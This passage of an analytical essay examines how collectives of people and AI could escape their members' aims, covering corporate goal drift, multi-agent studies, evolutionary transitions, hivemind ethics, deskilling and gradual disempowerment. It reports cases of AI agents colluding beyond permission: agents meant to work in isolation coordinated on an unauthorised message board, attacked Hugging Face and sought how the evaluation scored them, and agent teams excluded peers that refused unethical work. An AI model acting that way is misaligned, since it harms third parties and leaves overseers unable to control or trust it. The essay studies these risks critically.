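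Each director can hold four combinations of views on the two premises, so a board of three has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations. If all are equally likely, the dilemma has about a 9% chance of arising (six of the 64), and the chance rises towards 25% as the board grows. It can be much higher if the premises are more persuasive. For example, if each premise convinces 60% of people, and their views on the two are unrelated, only 36% will accept both, so a large group will almost certainly approve each premise and reject the conclusion. In practice, people's views on related matters tend to go together, which makes the dilemma rarer.

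In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that an organisation has a strong reason to follow the premises, because others need to rely on what it has said before. An insurer that told its regulator in March that the agents were accurate and its bank in May that the plan was lawful can't easily announce in June that the plan makes no sense. To stay consistent, an organisation must sometimes act on a judgement that most of its members reject, and in this sense the judgement belongs to the group.

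Three directors in one room would probably notice the problem and talk it over. This is harder in a large company, where one department may rule on accuracy, another on the law, and a manager who trusts both reports then signs the order. Nobody asks the staff as a whole what they think of the result. The dilemma explains how a group reaches a particular judgement, but not how it could have a lasting goal that differs from what its members want.

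### How a measure replaces a goal

This happens partly through the narrow inputs that Danzig describes. The insurer's owners may want a company that will still be sound in thirty years, but nobody can observe that today, so the board pays managers according to quarterly profit. Suppose that cutting safety inspections of insured factories would save $1 million this quarter and lead to $10 million of claims three years later. A manager who refuses misses her target, and her replacement makes the cut and is promoted. After several rounds, most senior managers are people who hit their quarterly targets, and the company behaves as if it cared only about the next quarter, though perhaps none of the managers would have chosen this.

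The drift depends on how long the bad effects take to appear and whether anyone else is watching for them. It doesn't always happen, since the engineers in He and colleagues' study also had a crude output target and seem not to have gamed it.

Employees also resist such drift, sometimes for selfish reasons. Yudkowsky gives the example of an executive who passes up company profit because she fears personal liability. He adds that corporations rarely pursue interests that conflict with the personal interests of everyone in them. This makes companies less efficient, but it also makes them less dangerous to outsiders.

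### What changes when the parts are machines

Much of that resistance goes away if machines do the work. Hillis noticed an early form of this in customer service. Employees used to be able to ignore a company policy when it was unkind or made no sense in a particular case. Once the policy is part of the software, they can't solve the customer's problem even if they want to.

AI agents take this further because a company doesn't need their consent or pay them wages, though it does pay for computing power. Employees can resign or go to the press, so a company planning something most of its staff find repugnant has to expect that some will. Whether agents would provide a similar check depends on their training. A well-aligned agent might refuse a harmful order more reliably than an employee who needs the salary, but replacing employees with agents trained only to obey would remove the check.

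Copying an AI system is also a much easier way to grow than hiring, since a company may need months to recruit one good lawyer. Yudkowsky expected copies to cooperate perfectly, which no human workforce does. He also pointed out that a company can't redesign its employees' brains, while the owner of an AI system can improve the system itself.

Communication limits human organisations as well. Ten people form 45 pairs, but a thousand form 499,500, so large firms rely on a hierarchy. According to *The UFAI among us*, companies are good at passing information down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up. Agents share their work quickly, which helps the company but leaves outsiders less time to respond. Danzig notes that societies developed their controls on bureaucracies and markets over centuries, as those institutions were themselves developing, and he expects societies to have much less time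 to develop controls on machines.

Runciman's main worry follows from this. States and corporations have never entirely escaped their human make-up, he writes, and thinking machines may change that.

### Whether groups of AI agents behave worse than single agents

Losing the human check might matter less if the agents themselves refuse to do harm. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether agents still behave well when they work together. The researchers gave the same tasks to a single AI agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model, with roles such as manager, specialist and intern.

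In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents had to give business advice in situations that had led real companies into trouble with American regulators. In one, they had to advise a regional bank on how to grow its profits, which the lender Countrywide had done by discriminating against some of its borrowers. The other two tasks were software projects. One was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

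On average, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. An AI judge scored the business proposals from 1 to 7 against Anthropic's published principles for its models. With the model Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source found the same difference.

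The transcripts suggest this happened because agents that handled one narrow part of a problem overlooked the ethical limits on the whole, as the insurer's departments might. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued without it. Having agents review the work did not eliminate the gap.

Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model behaves this way. They chose tasks in which harm was profitable, so a more effective group would tend to do more of it, and the results don't show how often this happens in other settings. Opus 4.1 is also more than a year old. The experiment does show that a team of well-behaved agents can behave worse than each agent alone.

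A group's moral judgement can shift even without a profit motive. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six language models classic moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Copies of the same model discussed each case in groups of two or three for six rounds and rated how acceptable the harmful act was. When the dilemma involved direct harm, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great for groups as for a single model. There was no clear change when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch.

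Whether this is worse behaviour depends on one's ethics, since some philosophers think it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Human groups shift in the same direction. People seem to shift because they pay more attention to consequences, while some of the models gave less weight to moral rules and others became more impartial between strangers and friends. Either way, a person who might be sacrificed for the majority has reason to care about the shift.

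Other experiments have found groups settling on views that their members did not favour at first. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents had to agree on one of two words, and interaction sometimes strengthened and sometimes reversed their initial preference. The size of the effect varied widely between models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied political opinions. Groups that began evenly split over gender self-identification consistently moved to support it, but when about nine in ten agents initially opposed it, nearly all groups ended up opposing it.

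It is unsurprising that a nine-tenths majority wins, but this matters because whoever sets the starting opinions could lock in a view that the agents would have abandoned if they had started evenly split. The effect did not appear for every model or question.

Discussion does not reliably make groups of agents wiser, either. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports on 1,980 discussions, each among five agents, on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had debated. The agents matched people on the quality of the process, but their joint reasoning improved only slightly, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones.

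None of these groups included a person. A human member might raise the objection that the agents had dropped, but the others could work around her, as they did with the agents that refused.

### Agents that coordinated without permission

Researchers set up the group in all of these experiments, but in July 2026 one formed by itself during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation used about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. They found a way to communicate and formed teams, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents had done.

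METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, nearly 60 per agent. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that together they pursued goals they could not have reached individually. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find a few agents that had each escaped separately.

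It is less clear that the group had a goal of its own. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Each had been given an evaluation to pass, so each may have had that aim before it contacted the others, and cooperating then gave them a way to pursue it. If so, the case differs from that of the insurer's board, whose decision departs from what most members want, though the difference did little to lessen the harm to Hugging Face.

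Shen and colleagues recommend that developers test organisations of agents separately from the models the agents run on. The incident also shows a limit of this remedy, because a developer can test only the groups it knows about, and OpenAI had set up its agents to work alone.

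## What happens to the people inside the collective

People who join a superhuman collective would share in its abilities, but they might come to depend on it for their work, their information and many of their decisions. The most optimistic account of how this would affect them comes from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and a much more worrying one comes from evolutionary biology.

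### Heylighen's case for closer integration

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen first made the optimistic case in 2000, in *The superorganism* on the Principia Cybernetica Web, and expanded it in *The Global Superorganism* (2007). He describes world society as a superorganism, a living system whose parts are organisms, with computer networks as its nervous system. He expected these networks to grow into a "global brain" that learns, solves problems and acts. In one of his examples, a person only has to think that it is time to go home, and software finds a fast, cheap cab, sends it to her and pays for the ride.

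Heylighen knew that many readers would compare this to Stalin or to the Borg, a *Star Trek* species that absorbs people into a single mind, and he thought both comparisons were wrong. He argued that a more specialised society gives people a wider choice of education and work, and that cheaper transport and communication let them move and speak more freely. Specialised organisations also depend on one another, which makes it harder for any of them to dominate the rest. He therefore expected integration to restrain dictators and robber barons more than ordinary people.

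He accepted that integration brings rules, but compared them to the traffic code. Drivers give up the freedom to choose their side of the road, which lets them travel much further. He thought society could tolerate a few hermits, but that hardly anyone would want to leave, because life without society's support is mostly a struggle for food and shelter.

Heylighen mostly uses "freedom" to mean having many options. The slave with a kind master in Philip Pettit's example can have many options too, but the master can take them away at any time. A member of a collective could be in the same position if the collective supplied everything she needed and could withdraw it at will. Heylighen writes that most people already depend wholly on society for food, water and energy. This dependence is fairly safe while they can choose among many suppliers. But he expects global competition to leave fewer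 suppliers of each product, and in some fields a single worldwide monopoly.

His argument from mutual dependence works better for organisations than for the people in them. He gives the example of a hospital that replaces its own cleaning department with an outside firm. The hospital now cares only whether the rooms are clean, so the firm can decide how to clean them, and since it serves many hospitals, no single hospital can control it. But the cleaner does not gain this independence. Her new employer may dictate every step of her work, and it depends on her much less than she depends on it.

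Heylighen also relied on what he said was a continuing increase in freedom and democracy. That was a reasonable reading in 2000, but Freedom House, which rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, found that more countries declined than improved in every year from 2006 to 2024. The trend can therefore no longer support his prediction, although this does not show that integration caused the decline.

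### What Ashby's law implies about freedom

Heylighen's most original argument uses the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Hillis applied to corporations. Under this law, a system needs a different response for each problem that calls for one. If a repair service receives 12 kinds of fault that each need a different repair, and its staff know only three of those repairs, they can fix at most three kinds, however hard they work.

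The law also limits what a manager can control directly. If 50 repairers each know 20 repairs that nobody else knows, a manager who wants to dictate every job has to know all 1,000. It is much easier to check whether the fault is gone and leave the method to the repairer. Heylighen adds a related law from the cyberneticist Arvid Aulin, by which an organisation needs fewer levels of management as the people lower down get better at regulating their own work. He concludes that a society of identical, obedient Borg would be inefficient, and that to survive, a superorganism should encourage its members to develop freely and try different strategies. Even ant colonies find food more efficiently when some ants stray from the trail.

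This is a good argument against treating people as interchangeable, but it does not show that they will stay free. Ashby's law concerns how many different responses a system has, regardless of who or what supplies them. The repair service could learn the nine missing repairs by hiring nine people or by installing nine programs. Heylighen himself expected machines to take over more and more intellectual work, which would make the system less dependent on people for variety. For now, people add variety that copies of one AI model lack, though models from other developers could also supply some of it.

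AI could also make close supervision practical. The manager of 50 repairers left them alone because she could not know all 1,000 of their repairs. If she can assign each repairer an AI agent that knows that person's 20 repairs, she can have every step checked. Under Ashby's law, workers are protected from such control only while their supervisors have a smaller range of responses than they do.

Even a collective that needs human variety needs only the kinds that help it. It might reward an engineer for proposing an unusual design but punish her for joining a strike. Many of the freedoms people value, such as practising an unpopular religion or working fewer hours, do little or nothing for an organisation's performance, so Heylighen's argument gives a collective no reason to protect them.

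In an undated slide, *Large Machines in the Global Brain*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard writes that the largest nodes of a growing global brain must eventually be machines, and that their size will give them a strong influence on its values. He thinks people are right to fear this, given how long they have had to struggle for a broad say in social values. The slide gives no supporting argument, but the largest nodes would presumably be machines because a person's brain can't grow to match a data centre.

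How much this matters depends on how the collective combines its members' views. If everyone has one vote, a large machine counts for no more than a person, and perhaps for nothing. But if influence depends on how much work each member does, one machine that does as much as 1,000 people will outweigh 100 human colleagues by ten to one. Heylighen suggested that the global brain could judge the authority of documents, ideas and people by the references they receive from other authoritative sources, as Google's search engine did with web pages. If machines wrote most of the references, this method would give them much of the influence.

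### How parts lost their independence in evolution

Heylighen's picture of society as an organism is less comforting in light of how organisms evolved. Biologists call it a "major transition in individuality" when separate living things become parts of a larger one. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. In each case the parts lost much of their independence. Most cells in a human body, for example, can't have descendants outside it, and a cell that divides without restraint is cancerous.

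The complex cell, from which all animals and plants descend, began as a partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey treats this as a warning in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), because nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the partner that starts a merger will control the result. People made AI, but in a true merger they could become essential but subordinate, as the mitochondria did.

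Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that people and AI might one day form a single evolutionary individual. In their scenario, people provide reproduction and energy, and AI serves as the information centre. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) reports that they see early signs of this in AI systems that influence whom people marry, what work they get and which schools admit them. People train AI and then adapt to it, and the more they rely on it for memory and decisions, the harder it becomes to manage without it.

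Hochberg does not think such a change would necessarily be threatening, because in earlier transitions the parts also lost some autonomy and the result was more complex and stable forms of life. That may be true of the whole, but the parts don't necessarily benefit. A beehive can be more stable than a solitary bee even though most of its workers never reproduce. A person inside a collective benefits from its stability only if she also lives well there. Rainey and Hochberg recognise that how people fare is at stake. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes their aim as cooperative integration that preserves human agency.

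### How selection could act on people and AI together

Natural selection acts only on things that differ from one another, have offspring that resemble them, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those differences. A person and her AI assistant could work closely together all day without meeting these conditions. For the pair to evolve as a unit, it would have to produce new pairs that resemble it.

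In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey describes an experiment in which outside rules supplied the missing conditions. Researchers placed equal numbers of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. The bacteria differed only in fluorescent colour, although the green ones grew faster. Every 48 hours the researchers discarded half the communities and started two new ones with samples from each of the rest.

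When the researchers chose the surviving communities at random, the green bacteria took over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mix of the two colours, both survived. Selection between communities overcame the advantage that green bacteria had within each one. The bacteria did not need to cooperate or form a larger organism beforehand, because the researchers decided which groups would reproduce.

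Rainey calls such an arrangement a scaffold. He thinks governments or customs could create one for people and AI, for example by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and giving each child a copy of the software that their parents' devices had developed. He thinks people are very unlikely to evolve into something like a beehive, but he considers a partnership with AI much more feasible. He worries that someone could set one up with bad intentions.

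His 2026 paper distinguishes three routes by which people and AI might join. Present systems meet only part of what they require:

| Kind of AI | What would have to happen | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems that do not reproduce | People's success in having children comes to depend on using the system | The combination of person and AI has no offspring of its own |
| AI systems that reproduce | They form their own evolving lineages and become tied to people, as two species can | Developers largely decide which systems to copy and change, and people can switch between them |
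| AI that children inherit | A lasting rule gives each child an AI system derived from those of its parents | Families pass on some devices and accounts, but no such rule exists |

Rainey places today's large language models among the systems that persist but do not reproduce. Developers retrain them, and each version keeps some of what earlier versions gained, but this does not create lineages of human–AI pairs. Such systems could still change which people do well and have children, but they would not produce a new evolutionary individual on their own.

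The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey sets out conditions for a transition and does not predict that one will happen. A transition would also be slow because human generations are long. The bacterial communities went through 35 rounds in ten weeks, whereas 35 human generations would take nearly a thousand years. People would have a long time to notice and repeal a rule about inherited AI, which bacteria and mitochondria could not do.

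Companies could change much faster. Rainey points out that businesses vary and compete but do not usually reproduce. A company that stored its routines, training and decision methods in an AI system could copy the system to a new site and recruit new people around it. Fast-food chains already do something similar by giving each new branch the same manual, but an AI copy could include most of what managers know. Competition would favour companies whose copies worked well, and Rainey expects these companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

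A company can replace most of its staff within a few years, so people who refuse to follow the system might soon be gone without anyone having fewer children or human biology changing. This mechanism remains speculative. Thore Schönfeldt, whose ideas about business structures Rainey acknowledges, writes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that it is still unclear how people and reproducing AI systems could come under this kind of selection.

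Evolving as a unit would not be enough to give a company a mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) argues that a human–AI composite could gain some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to become a cognitive one. The people inside could therefore lose their independence to a collective that has no experiences and does not benefit from their loss.

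The comparison with cells is weakest in assuming that parts must lose their independence for the whole to work. Heylighen compares human society to sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can survive alone as well as together. He adds that cells in an animal specialise early and permanently, while people can change occupation when demand or opportunity changes. If this remains true, people have a protection that mitochondria lack, but only while they keep skills they can use elsewhere.

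### The philosophical defence of merging

Some philosophers doubt that losing one's separateness would be so bad. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2020) uses "hivemind" in two senses. In the broad sense, people remain individuals but together form another agent that matters morally, as a couple or a company might. In the narrow sense, they dissolve into the collective and cannot be recovered as separate beings. Danaher and Petersen think the difference is one of degree.

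They also distinguish two ways of merging. People merge rationally when they share beliefs, plans and goals, and they merge in experience when they see or feel the same things. A superhuman collective needs much rational merging but could do without merged experience.

Danaher and Petersen mainly defend the narrow kind of hivemind, as one desirable future among several. Their case rests on goods that people already value:

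- Lovers and close friends try to overcome the barriers between them, and shared experience would remove the barriers completely.
- Groups solve problems that no individual can solve, and modern research increasingly needs large teams.
- People favour themselves over others partly because they believe they are separate, so a merged mind could be more impartial.
- Many accounts of a meaningful life involve belonging to something larger, and a collective could outlast any of its members.

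The argument from problem-solving is the most relevant to a superhuman collective, but it gives little support to the narrow kind. Danaher and Petersen are right that finding a cure for cancer matters more than who finds it, but that is a reason to join a productive research group, not to merge with its members. Laboratory staff can develop a drug together and still lead separate lives. Danaher and Petersen would need to show that merging solves important problems that ordinary cooperation can't, and they offer no evidence of this.

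The argument about friendship has a similar weakness, because someone who loves a friend usually wants that friend to remain a different person. Danaher and Petersen question why intimacy should require separateness, and add that broad hiveminds would preserve some separateness anyway. The second point makes broad hiveminds more attractive, but not narrow ones.

They also consider past regimes that sacrificed individuals for the group. They answer that communist governments wanted equality and an end to capitalism, not a group mind, and that better technology might remove some of the obstacles. But people in those countries suffered because their rulers could sacrifice them and they could not refuse. Technology that joined minds more closely would not solve this problem, and could make it worse if rulers controlled the connection.

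Danaher and Petersen therefore insist on consent. One might object that nobody can validly agree to join a hivemind, just as many people think nobody can validly agree to slavery. Danaher and Petersen reply that slavery is terrible because the slave remains an individual but has lost his freedom, and that a person who keeps her individuality in a hivemind should be free to leave. If joining would end her individuality, they think it is more like voluntary euthanasia, which many people believe a person can rationally choose. They recommend trying moderate forms of hivemind before taking any irreversible step.

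This reply covers the two extremes better than the cases in between. Suppose a collective manages a member's calendar, then her money, and later most of her decisions at work. After ten years she is still an individual and legally free to leave, but leaving isn't practical because she no longer knows how to do her job without the system and all her colleagues use it. Because she merged gradually, no one ever asked for her consent to the whole change.

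Danaher and Petersen argue that people are already drifting towards hiveminds through phones and shared software, and that each further step could be reasonable by the standards people hold at the time. But if those standards change along with the people, a member's approval at the end is weak evidence that she would have agreed at the beginning. A right to exit helps only if she can still live without the collective when she wants to leave.

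### Whether AI makes people more alike, less skilled and more deferential

Heylighen's argument depends on members who differ from one another, can judge for themselves and can switch to other work. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that using AI can weaken all three, which supports his critics on this point. However, most of the experiments lasted hours or months, and none tested a superhuman collective.

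The experiment at Procter & Gamble found that technical and commercial staff stopped proposing different kinds of product from each other once they used AI. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports a similar effect across countries. In that study, 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, and the Americans gained more efficiency from them.

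These results bear on Ashby's law, because each writer may produce a better text with AI while the group produces less varied ones. Heylighen could reply that a collective that loses variety will perform worse and have to correct the mistake. That may happen where the loss quickly costs money. But no manager sees the proposals her staff would have written without AI, so the loss could last a long time. Heylighen expected global communication to make people converge on common standards, and he saw this mostly as a reason society would hold together.

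Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people notice when AI is wrong. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is often wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

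So people deferred often enough that bad advice left them worse off than no advice. Using the chatbot could still be sensible for each of them. If the two effects stayed the same size, a person would gain on average as long as the chatbot was right more than 15/40 of the time, or about 38%. But people who consult the same model tend to go wrong on the same questions, so a group whose members each gain from deferring may lose the ability to catch the model's mistakes.

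Some evidence on lost skills comes from experienced professionals. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

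That is a fall of about a fifth in a short time, among doctors who had each performed thousands of examinations. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain some of the fall. The result also does not show how well the doctors did with the AI. The fall matters most when the system fails, or when a doctor wants to work somewhere without it.

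Randomised trials show more clearly that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant were not clearly faster, and they scored 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. Some of the developers with the assistant learned well by asking it to explain things, while others had it write the code.

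*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a larger trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who practised without AI, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam where no one could use it. Another group used a chatbot that gave hints designed by teachers instead of full answers. They did 127% better in practice than the students without AI, and about as well on the exam.

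People may therefore still remain able to change roles, as Heylighen hopes, but this depends on how a collective designs its tools. A school has a reason to choose the version that gives hints, because its purpose is to teach. A company that wants the work done today has less reason to, especially if it expects machines to do that work by the time its employees have learned it.

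## What happens to people whom the collective no longer needs

A company that expects machines to take over a job soon has little reason to train people for it. Several writers think the same reasoning could spread to schools, wages and even voting rights. Their argument has three steps:

1. States and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need their work, their taxes and their custom.
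2. A superhuman collective would need these much less, since its machines could do most of the work and bring in most of the income.
3. The pressure on institutions to serve ordinary people would therefore weaken.

Institutions look after people partly because they need them, but also because of laws, elections, habit and sympathy. The argument includes no estimate of how much each reason contributes. Someone can accept all three steps and still expect people to do well if the other reasons are strong enough without need, and most of the dispute is about whether they are.

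### What a strike is worth

Being needed gives people bargaining power, as an invented example shows. Suppose ordinary people want better schools, and those in charge would have to give up 10 units of output a year to provide them. Total output is 100 units a year, and a strike would remove half of what ordinary people produce. If ordinary people produce 80% of the output, a strike would remove 40 units, so those in charge will build the schools. If they produce 10%, a strike would remove only 5 units, and those in charge will refuse, even though the schools would be just as useful. The two losses are equal when ordinary people produce 20% of the output.

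The result changes if machines also make the region richer:

| Total output | Ordinary people produce | A strike costs | The demand costs | Cheaper for those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 40 | 10 | Agree |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 10 | Refuse |
| 1,000 | 80 | 40 | 10 | Agree |
| 1,000 | 80 | 40 | 100 | Refuse |

In the last two rows, people produce 8% of the output, far below the 20% threshold. They can still win the same schools as before, because a strike would still cause as large a loss. They lose if they ask for a tenth of the new, larger output. A falling share therefore stops people from keeping pace with growth, but it makes them poorer than before only if the value of what they produce also falls.

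The example assumes that the machines keep working when people stop. As long as machines have to wait for people at certain steps, a strike by the few people who do those steps could halt far more production than their own. This gives the collective another reason to automate those steps.

### From Drexler's warning to gradual disempowerment

Eric Drexler made an early version of the argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He wrote that most people in most states work, will grow up to work, or raise future workers. He argued that a state with such machines and advanced AI would not need that work and could discard people. He pointed out that totalitarian states had killed millions of their own citizens even when they still needed labour.

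Drexler's warning depends on rulers who are willing to kill. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if nobody wants that and no AI system tries to seize power. The paper applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines, so an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want.

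Kulveit and colleagues say people keep institutions aligned in two ways. People do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product, and without trying because institutions can't run without human labour and thought. The researchers think the second way may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state that could do without them.

In the economy, companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and most of them earn it by working. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century. If machines do the work, ordinary people lose that income and companies have less reason to make what they want.

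Companies with nothing against their staff could still replace them with AI to stay competitive. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not. Human labour also comes with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll contributions, while AI systems carry few such costs. Once people expect a skill to lose its value, employers and students stop investing in it, which leaves people less able to compete with machines when they arrive.

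Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. This could happen if AI companies and households compete for the same land and energy. An AI company that can earn more from a field by putting a data centre on it than a farmer can by farming it will outbid the farmer. Food could then become too expensive for people who no longer earn wages, even if entertainment costs almost nothing.

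Culture has had a different safeguard. Harmful ideas have often spread, but an ideology that ruined its believers' communities tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems come to write, pass on and respond to much of what circulates, such an ideology could survive without healthy human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

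People could also lose influence over culture while their own part of it flourishes. This would resemble the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

States depend on people to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and to use their judgement in writing and applying the law. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to pay for education. If machines also draft and interpret legislation, citizens might need other machines to understand their rights. Elections could continue throughout, with politicians choosing among options that their AI advisers had prepared.

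### How one failure leads to another

Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, which might help these three systems correct each other. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking.

Fixing a problem in one part of society can also worsen problems in another. Suppose wages collapse, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Households can buy food again, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, so the state gains leverage over them just when it needs them least. If people then ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, it also gains power over what they read.

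*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the trouble begins with culture, where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Distorted values lead to bad policy, which lets companies adopt AI carelessly, and more AI distorts values further. As evidence, the paper says that social media recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and swayed elections, but researchers disagree about how large those effects were. Whether culture comes first may not matter much, because the wage mechanism would work even in a society with excellent values if it had no policy to replace lost pay.

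The process could also start well before machines replace anyone. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents alone. If such teams outperform people who work without AI, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while humans still hold all the jobs. A superhuman collective in its mixed stage would be a very large team of this kind. Outsiders who wanted to avoid the drift would have to work more slowly and might lose customers.

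### What oil-rich states suggest

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine gave the argument a more economic form in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can affect whether those in power stay there. Silicon Valley technology companies, for example, have even done their engineers' laundry, because good engineers were hard to hire. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason and may weaken the second.

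Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' work for income. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them rely on oil revenue. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine think one important cause is that a government funded by natural resources has no financial reason to educate people it does not need to tax.

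Oil-rich states vary widely in how well they treat their people, though. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, each was ruled by one autocrat for decades afterwards, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 but were still at 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

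Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising built welfare states to prevent one. Oman's sultan, for example, had come to power during a rebellion. So people whose labour is not needed can still get a lot from an autocrat who fears them. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone from a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and put down revolts with autonomous drones. They add that a ruler can withdraw concessions made out of fear once the fear has passed.

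Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident, and its living standards are among the highest in the world. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

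The share of government revenue that comes from resources clearly does not alone determine how ordinary people fare. By Drago and Laine's figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining, yet nearly three quarters of Congo's people live on less than $2.15 a day. A reader who commented on *the intelligence curse* objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for Norway's institutions to explain the whole gap. Congo has suffered long wars, for instance, and its resource income per person is tiny compared with Norway's. Comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea is more informative because their incomes were similar.

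Scholars also disagree about whether the curse exists. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades, instead of comparing rich and poor ones at a single time, and found no general tendency for oil to make governments less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that autocracies with a lot of oil have been less likely to become democracies, but only since about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the timing supports the argument from lost need, because oil can free a government from needing its taxpayers only when the government receives the profits.

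Some writers on AI claim more than this research supports. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the text that AI models process, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have kept political power away from ordinary citizens while paying for their schools and hospitals, which makes them better examples of domination than of poverty.

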